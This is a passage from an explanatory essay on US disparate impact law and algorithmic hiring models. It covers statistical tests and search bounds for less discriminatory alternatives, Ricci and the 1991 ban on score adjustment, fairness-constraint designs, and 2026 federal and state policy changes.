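*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) turns the third step into a significance test. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm improves on the current one by the chosen amounts. To reject it, an analyst has to show that an alternative is accurate enough for the first group, accurate enough for the second, and less unequal between them. Model B would fail this standard at zero tolerance because it makes ten more mistakes about men than Model A does.

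The analyst splits the data at random, uses one half to find a promising alternative by any method, and tests it on the other half. If the procedure required only one split, an analyst could cheat by trying several and reporting the best. To limit the effect of one lucky split, Auerbach and colleagues repeat the whole procedure several times, take the median p-value, and reject the null hypothesis only if it is below 2.5 per cent.

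Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol the 3 per cent of patients with the highest risk scores in a special care programme. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the Black patients it enrolled were sicker than the white patients it enrolled, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. In one of the seven splits, enrolled Black patients had an average of 6.3 chronic illnesses in the following year and enrolled white patients had 5.1. An alternative that predicted illness enrolled patients with an average of about 7.4 in each group, so it selected sicker patients from both groups and nearly closed the gap. The median p-value was 0.0001. They could establish a reduction in the disparity of as much as 64 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

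That result depends on measuring accuracy by the number of illnesses among the patients enrolled. When they used those patients' health costs instead, which are closer to what the hospital's algorithm predicted, they could no longer establish that an improvement existed. An employer that gets to define success may be able to choose a definition under which no less discriminatory alternative can be shown to exist.

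The test also needs outcomes for everyone. The hospital had them because it kept records on patients it did not enrol, but employers don't know how rejected applicants would have performed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a test for this situation. Its null hypothesis is again that no less discriminatory alternative exists, so in both tests a shortage of data favours the employer.

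### When a search comes up empty

An employer that has looked for an alternative and found none would like to use that as evidence. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a way to show that more of the same searching is unlikely to pay. A developer retrains a model $k$ times, discards any version that isn't accurate enough, and records the smallest gap so far, $u$. With 95 per cent confidence, the expected reduction from training one more model is at most

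$$u\left[1-\left(\frac{k-1}{0.05}+1\right)^{-1/(k-1)}\right].$$

The term in brackets is an upper limit on the probability that the next model has a smaller gap than all earlier ones. If the smallest gap so far is 6 points, the bound is 2.6 points after 10 models, 0.44 after 100 and 0.06 after 1,000. The developer stops once the bound falls below a threshold, which should reflect the cost of training another model and the value of a smaller gap. Like a confidence sequence, the bound holds however often the developer checks it. With finite data, it also relies on an assumption about how much better the best models look by chance than they really are.

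Hays and colleagues tested this search on income, employment and mortgage data. The gap between white people and everyone else often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. They trained about 4 million models at an estimated computing cost of \$165. Commercial models usually learn from much more data, which makes them more expensive to train and probably more similar to one another.

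The bound applies to the expected gain from the next model, which can be small even when a rare model would bring a large gain. Suppose one model in 1,000 has no gap and the rest have a gap of 6 points. The next model will reduce the gap by 0.006 points on average, so a developer with a threshold of 0.01 points would be right to stop. But training 1,000 more models would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one with no gap, and would cost about 4 cents at the prices Hays and colleagues report, so a court should examine the threshold closely.

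The developer may also have searched too narrowly. Retraining one kind of model shows little about other kinds, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different families of models as well as versions of the same one, using mortgage lending as its example. Gillis and colleagues can prove that no alternative exists, but only among linear models with the features and data supplied. If the delivery company never recorded how applicants did on a dispatching exercise, no search of its records will find a model that uses those results. A failed search can therefore show that the developer made a serious effort, but not that the employer has no better way to hire.

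### Who should search

Title VII puts the burden of proof at the third step on the plaintiff. After *Griggs*, however, several appeals courts required employers to show at the second step that no acceptable alternative existed, and that approach has not entirely disappeared. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), the Eighth Circuit considered a ban on beards for delivery drivers, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. It held that the employer had to prove that no effective alternative existed, and that a medical exception would have been one. The Uniform Guidelines also expect an employer that validates a test to make "a reasonable effort" to find alternatives.

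Black and colleagues want courts to revive the employer's duty to look for alternatives and apply it to algorithms. To prove business necessity, an employer would have to show that it had made a reasonable search for a less discriminatory model before using the one it chose. It would need data on applicants' groups, a way to measure disparities before and after release, and a record of why it stopped searching. Plaintiffs could still propose an alternative the employer had missed. The federal housing department's 2013 rule left the burden of proving an alternative on plaintiffs for the usual reason, that neither side should have to prove a negative. The proposal mostly avoids that objection because it requires evidence of a search, not proof that nothing better exists.

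The practical case for requiring developers to search for less discriminatory models is strong. Developers already try many models to improve accuracy, and recording the gap between groups for each one adds little work. A plaintiff, by contrast, has to sue, obtain the data, hire experts and then search for a model that the developer may already have thrown away. But the duty makes more sense for a vendor with millions of applicants than for a firm with 50 dispatchers, whose search would mostly pick up chance differences.

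A duty to keep records creates a further risk for employers. Under Black and colleagues' proposal, a rejected model with a smaller gap could be evidence that the employer knew of an alternative. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms merely for having rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory, because this will often happen in an honest search. In their experiments, the best of 100 models was frequently among the 99 rejected. If firms could be held liable for any model they rejected, they would be safest training only one.

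These positions conflict less if the court looks at what the developer could have known. Suppose Models D and E had the same accuracy and the same gap in testing, the company picked D, and a year of data on real applicants then showed that E would have had a smaller gap. The company did nothing wrong by picking D, but it has no good reason to keep using D. Laufer and colleagues leave open which of these facts should matter more to a court. The statute suggests an answer, because an employer is liable when it "refuses to adopt" the alternative, and the company cannot refuse E before anyone has shown it that E is better.

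## Whether an employer may train a model to meet the constraint

Suppose the delivery company replaces Model A with Model B because B has the smaller gap between men and women. Of 1,000 male applicants, B passes 30 fewer than A would have. A man whom A would have passed but B rejects could argue that he lost his chance because of his sex, since the company chose B for its effect on women. Title VII protects men from disparate treatment as much as it protects women.

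The conflict affects every fairness constraint, because nobody can measure or reduce a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which group. An employer has to collect that information to detect disparate impact, but it may not treat anyone differently because of it. Whether a constraint is lawful therefore depends largely on when the developer uses the information and what changes as a result.

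### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59. The city could promote only from among the top scorers, which left ten white candidates eligible for lieutenant, and seven white and two Hispanic candidates eligible for captain. Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it did not. The city threw out the results, and seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

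In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the plaintiffs. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the exam results because of race, and that wanting to avoid a disparate impact suit did not excuse this. An employer may do so only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The plaintiffs accepted that the pass rates made out a prima facie case, but Kennedy held that a significant statistical disparity alone is "far from a strong basis in evidence" of liability, because an employer with a job-related exam and no better alternative would win. New Haven had based its exams on a detailed analysis of the jobs, and it had little evidence of an equally valid alternative.

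A developer who reacts only to a low impact ratio is in much the same position as New Haven. The ratio bears on the first step of the legal inquiry, while liability also depends on business necessity and the alternatives. (Even the first step was less certain than the ratios suggest. By a plain z-test, only the gap between white and Hispanic candidates for lieutenant exceeds 1.96 standard deviations. The gap between white and Black candidates for the same job is 1.93.)

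But Kennedy also wrote that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. He objected to changing the rules after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. Much of the argument about learned models is over whether training one is more like designing an exam or throwing out its results.

### The ban on adjusting scores

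Congress had already banned race norming, which closes a gap by reporting each applicant's test score as a percentile within their own racial group. The federal employment service reported many applicants' aptitude scores this way in the 1980s. If a raw score of 60 was higher than the scores of 70 per cent of Black test-takers and 45 per cent of white ones, the service reported a Black applicant with that score at the 70th percentile and a white applicant at the 45th.

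The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful for employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision has no exception for an employer with good intentions or a strong basis in evidence. It appears to rule out the repair that Feldman and colleagues proposed, which gives the same score to people who rank equally within their own groups.

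*Ricci* shows that the ban can also cover a rule that treats everybody alike. New Haven could have used banding, which means rounding the scores and treating candidates with the same rounded score as tied. Kennedy wrote that if the city had looked at the results and then adopted banding to make minority candidates' scores appear higher, it would have broken the 1991 ban. A developer who sees which applicants failed and then moves the cutoff for everyone to improve the ratio runs a similar risk.

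Courts have allowed different standards for men and women on some physical tests. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who managed 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit held that an employer may set different numbers for men and women if they reflect the same level of fitness given physiological differences between the sexes. This reasoning would be hard to extend to a dispatching test or to any test that divides applicants by race.

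It is less clear whether a score calculated from a résumé is an "employment-related test". A developer would gain little by arguing that it isn't, because the general prohibition on disparate treatment would still apply.

### Group-specific cutoffs and group as an input

Developers most often consider four designs, which use group data at different points. With group-specific cutoffs, the delivery company might pass men who score at least 0.6 and women who score at least 0.5. This is the most direct way to meet a constraint on selection rates, but the 1991 Act explicitly forbids it if the score counts as a test.

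A developer could instead make sex one of the model's features. A man and a woman with the same experience and answers would then receive different scores. That is disparate treatment on its face, and a gain in accuracy does not excuse it. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15 per cent more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but still found a violation, because the law protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man.

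*Manhart* complicates calibration. If women who score 0.6 succeed more often than men with the same score, adding sex as a feature could correct the error, but the employer would then be treating people differently by sex. It would be safer to look for the job-related facts about women that the model is missing.

### Group data used only in training

Most of the constraints in computer science follow a third design, in which the algorithm uses each person's group to fit the model, but the finished model does not take it as an input. Zafar and colleagues recommended their covariance constraint partly for this reason, and Seldonian algorithms can work the same way. Two applicants with the same features always get the same score, so on its face the model treats men and women alike.

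Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley examined this compromise in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). They found that such a method can indirectly treat the groups differently if other features partly reveal the group. In their invented hiring data, men on average had more work experience and shorter hair than women. The constrained model brought the hiring rates close together by rewarding long hair. It therefore helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model would have hired.

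The same thing could happen at the delivery company. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the company passes everyone with at least three years' experience.

| Experience | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Four years or more | 50 | 30 |
| Three years | 20 | 20 |
| Two years | 20 | 20 |
| One year or less | 10 | 30 |

It passes 70 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.71. Suppose that at every level of experience, 60 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men mention volunteering at a school, which has nothing to do with dispatching. A constrained model could count that mention as two extra years of experience and raise the cutoff to four years. It would then pass 54 men and 54 women. But it would reject eight women with three years' experience who did not mention volunteering, and pass two men with two years' experience who did.

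Separate cutoffs of four years for men and three for women would also equalise the rates, at 50 each, without passing anyone over for a less experienced person of the same sex. Lipton and colleagues proved more generally that separate cutoffs give the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. The most clearly unlawful design is therefore also the most efficient, and a developer who avoids it may produce a model that approximates it poorly.

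A constraint can also work by removing an unjustified penalty from the model. If the penalty was for career breaks, removing it makes the model fairer to everyone who took one, including men. The covariance and the impact ratio don't show whether the constraint removed such a penalty or added a reward for volunteering. A developer can find out by comparing the model's weights with and without the constraint and asking whether each change makes sense for the job. This is practical with a few dozen features but may be impossible with a large neural network.

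Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, suggested another way to use group data in training, without setting a target for selection rates. Suppose men and women are equal in number and skill, but supervisors rate every woman 10 points too low. Career breaks have no effect on performance, but 60 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have taken one. A model trained on these ratings without data on sex will deduct about 5.5 points for a career break, because a break makes it more likely that the person is a woman. If the developer includes sex while fitting the model, it will deduct the 10 points for being a woman and nothing for a break. The developer then gives every applicant the same value for sex when using the model, so sex doesn't affect anyone's rank.

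This method is easier to defend legally than a constraint on selection rates, since it uses sex only to stop other features from acting as proxies for sex. However, it does not guarantee any particular ratio. It also fails if supervisors mark down only the women who took breaks, because the data would then show a real link between breaks and ratings.

### Choosing among finished models

A developer can also fit several models without using group data, measure the gap in each, and release the one with the smallest gap that is accurate enough. The group data never affect a model's weights, so this design is the easiest to defend. It resembles an employer comparing draft exams before giving one, which *Ricci* allows. The third step of the statutory inquiry also presupposes that employers can adopt an alternative because it has less disparate impact.

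When the company compares the models still matters. If it compares them on past records before anyone applies, no applicant has a result to lose. But if it scores this month's applicants with both models and then keeps the one with the better ratio, the men who passed only under the rejected model are in much the same position as the New Haven firefighters.

### Kim and Bent

Two legal scholars defend race-aware models on different grounds. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), treats fairness constraints as a form of voluntary affirmative action. He concludes that they should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting scores, and that at least some would be constitutional when a government uses them. The best textual argument that the ban allows a training constraint is that there is no score to adjust until the model exists, and the finished model scores everyone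 by the same rule.

Pauline Kim, Raghavan's co-author, objects in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that this approach concedes too much, because affirmative action is an exception to equal treatment and so needs a special justification. In her view, the first question is whether a particular use of race disadvantages anyone because of race. Many uses, she argues, do not. Collecting more representative data, checking whether the ratings are biased and dropping an invalid feature all take account of race, but they disadvantage no one in this sense, since nobody is entitled to keep benefiting from a model's mistakes.

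*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) argues that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from testing a model and revising it for future applicants. The Second Circuit's decision in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) supports this argument. After the city replaced its promotion exam, a white officer lost the top ranking he had earned under the old one. The court held that *Ricci* did not apply, because Buffalo had overhauled its general procedure instead of rejecting one set of results for their racial makeup.

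Kim's argument is the stronger one for corrections that make a model more valid. It is weaker for a constraint that requires a ratio of 0.8, because that can change the result even when the model has no error. An employer using such a constraint may need something like Bent's defence, and the conditions on affirmative action are strict. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a plan must address a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, be temporary, and not unnecessarily harm other workers. A vendor that builds the same permanent ratio into every client's model, whatever the client's history, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

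*Weber* and *Johnson* still stand, but that defence has also become riskier because the EEOC voted in June 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. An employer that followed the guidelines could claim to have relied on them in good faith. According to DirectEmployers, good-faith reliance no longer protects actions taken after the rescission.

### The Justice Department's argument

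The most serious challenge to all four designs comes from the 9 June 2026 opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Its argument can be set out in five premises.

1. The Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government, not equal results, so an unintended disparity does not violate it.
2. The government may not pressure private employers into racial discrimination that it could not lawfully practise itself.
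3. Nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to watch racial outcomes and change their practices because of them.
4. An employer that changes a practice in order to alter the racial balance commits intentional discrimination, even if the new practice is neutral on its face.
5. Title VII must therefore have a narrower meaning that avoids the conflict.

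The narrower meaning treats disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. The opinion takes this approach from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* and from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly. This approach limits liability in three ways. The first limit is the rational-purpose reading of business necessity. The second is "robust causality", which requires plaintiffs to prove that the challenged practice caused the disparity, rather than outside circumstances or another practice. The third requires them to prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account. The employer wins if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

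For learned models, the third limit would allow no loss of accuracy, which rules out Model B. Even a model with the same measured accuracy might fail, because every measurement has a margin of error and an employer can nearly always dispute that the two models are equally accurate.

### Where the argument is open to attack

The third premise is partly true. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove features until a model passes a statistical test, and pymetrics built a limit on adverse impact into its models. Employers and vendors evidently respond to the threat of liability by looking at group outcomes.

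The fourth premise is harder to accept. The opinion claims that a neutral practice becomes discriminatory if its purpose is to change the racial balance, and it relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*. That refusal left in place a ruling for a school board that had adopted race-neutral admissions rules. The premise also conflicts with the opinion's own third limit. An employer that adopts an equally effective alternative because it has less racial impact changes a practice because of its racial effect. If that is intentional discrimination, employers are liable under the statute for refusing to discriminate. If it is not, choosing whichever of two equally good models has less racial impact should also be lawful.

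Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that former EEOC officials, including Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published on 1 July. The officials point out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, and that this wording does not mention motive. No other justice joined Scalia's concurrence, and the *Ricci* majority resolved the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination without striking down either. They add that *Callais* was about drawing electoral districts by race, and that the opinion cites no evidence that employers feel compelled to make race-based decisions. They also think that presuming tests are job related contradicts the statute.

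Their last point is especially strong. In 1991 Congress required employers to "demonstrate" business necessity, and it defined that word to include the burden of persuasion. Presuming that tests are job related returns much of that burden to the plaintiff. Robust causality is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs* if "outside circumstances" include unequal schooling. Duke Power lost that case even though its diploma requirement had a disparate impact largely because North Carolina had given Black children inferior schools.

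The evidence about employers' motives is more mixed than the rebuttal suggests, since New Haven did what the Justice Department fears. But under *Ricci*, employers that discard results without a strong basis in evidence can be sued for disparate treatment, which already gives them a reason not to overreact.

### What the opinion changes

The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind any court. Lawyers disagree about which agencies it binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Either way, a rejected applicant can still sue under the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that employers will use the opinion's arguments in court, where judges can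 accept or reject them.

The opinion also does not address the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. According to a footnote, age discrimination does not raise the same constitutional problem. The opinion therefore does not undermine the nationwide age claim against Workday.

Federal enforcement had changed before the 2026 opinion appeared. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Justice Department officials presented the opinion as a way to carry out the order.

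The four agencies that issued the Uniform Guidelines have been rescinding them separately. OPM, the successor to the Civil Service Commission, dropped them in July but still requires federal hiring tests to be job related and based on sound job analysis. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which took effect on 26 October, removed the Labor Department's copy along with other contractor regulations. The EEOC and the Justice Department sent their rescissions to the White House on 16 October, and the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results* still listed both as pending later that month. The EEOC planned for its rescission to take effect in January 2027.

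The loss of the Guidelines both helps and hurts employers. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the Guidelines supplied an accepted method for proving business necessity, which an employer must still prove if someone sues. Courts may keep using the same validation principles because those principles reflect decades of practice and precedent. The article advises employers to keep testing for disparities under the direction of lawyers, so that the results may be privileged, meaning that an opponent ordinarily cannot obtain them. Privilege would protect candid analysis, but it would also prevent plaintiffs from seeing the kind of record that Black and colleagues want developers to keep.

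Some employers may stop testing for gaps altogether. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates the decision whether to test. An employer that tests and finds a gap creates evidence that it knew about the gap, and it may face a disparate treatment claim if it acts on the finding. An employer that doesn't test may learn of a gap only when a plaintiff's expert calculates it.

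### Losing the records

On 21 July 2026, the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending its annual workforce reports. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, explain that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the report, known as the EEO-1, since 1966. It gives the number of employees by sex, race and type of job. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage stereotyping and discrimination. Opponents replied that the EEOC uses them to set priorities and guide investigations. The public had until 24 August to comment, according to Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. The EEOC had earlier estimated that the reports cost employers about \$273 million a year.

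These reports cover employees, not applicants, so ending them would not directly stop anyone from calculating an impact ratio. Their main use is to compare employers. If one delivery company has almost no Black dispatchers and similar companies in the same city have many, an investigator has a reason to look at how it hires. Without the reports, the EEOC would depend more on complaints, and rejected applicants rarely know how others fared.

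Applicant records matter more for testing a model. A separate part of the Uniform Guidelines requires employers to keep them, and DirectEmployers stresses that this duty does not depend on the EEO-1. The requirement was recently renewed, but the EEOC's agenda includes a proposal to rescind it too. If employers no longer had to ask applicants for their race and sex, many would probably stop.

Missing records weaken every calculation that depends on group membership. Suppose 200 people apply, but only half state their sex. Among those who do, the model passes 25 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.80. Among the other 100, it passes 50. If everyone it passed in that half was a man and everyone it rejected was a woman, the true ratio for all applicants is 0.27. If it was the other way round, the ratio is 2.8. Neither extreme is likely, but both are consistent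 with the records.

Even if the applicants who state their group are typical of all applicants, the usable sample is smaller. If only 40 per cent state their group, as in the pymetrics data, a certificate that would otherwise require 590 male and 590 female applicants requires about 1,475 of each.

Losing group records would mainly hurt whoever has to prove something. A plaintiff without them cannot get past the first step. An employer also needs them to change a practice lawfully, because under *Ricci* it must have strong evidence of likely liability before taking race-based action. The Justice Department's own theory depends on them too, since it would still allow statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

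### State law

State laws do not depend on the EEOC's guidance, and several states have recently strengthened theirs.

- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate impact rules under its Law Against Discrimination in December 2025. They cover automated hiring tools.
- **California** has applied its employment discrimination rules expressly to automated decision systems since October 2025. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well.
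- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for them. Employers must also tell people when they use AI in such decisions.

In 2024 Colorado's legislature passed an act requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact. In 2025 it postponed the act's effective date from February to June 2026. A presidential order of December 2025 then criticised the act, saying it might force models to give false results. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law on deceptive business practices, to explain when that law overrides state rules that require AI systems to alter "truthful outputs".

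That criticism assumes that an unconstrained model's output is true. If the model has learned from biased ratings, correcting it would bring its output closer to the truth. The criticism is stronger against a constraint that rewards an irrelevant feature to reach a ratio.

Support for disparate impact claims does not divide strictly by party. Constangy's *DOJ says EEOC's disparate impact standards are unconstitutional* lists Texas with California and New York among the states that have written disparate impact standards into law. Under Texas's 2025 AI act, however, a disparate impact alone does not prove an intent to discriminate.

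A national employer will usually want one hiring model that is lawful everywhere, so the strictest state's law may influence which model it uses in other states. But Title VII overrides any state law that requires an employer to do something Title VII forbids. If the Supreme Court accepted that choosing a neutral model because it has a smaller racial gap is intentional discrimination, employers could use that ruling to challenge state disparate impact laws as well.
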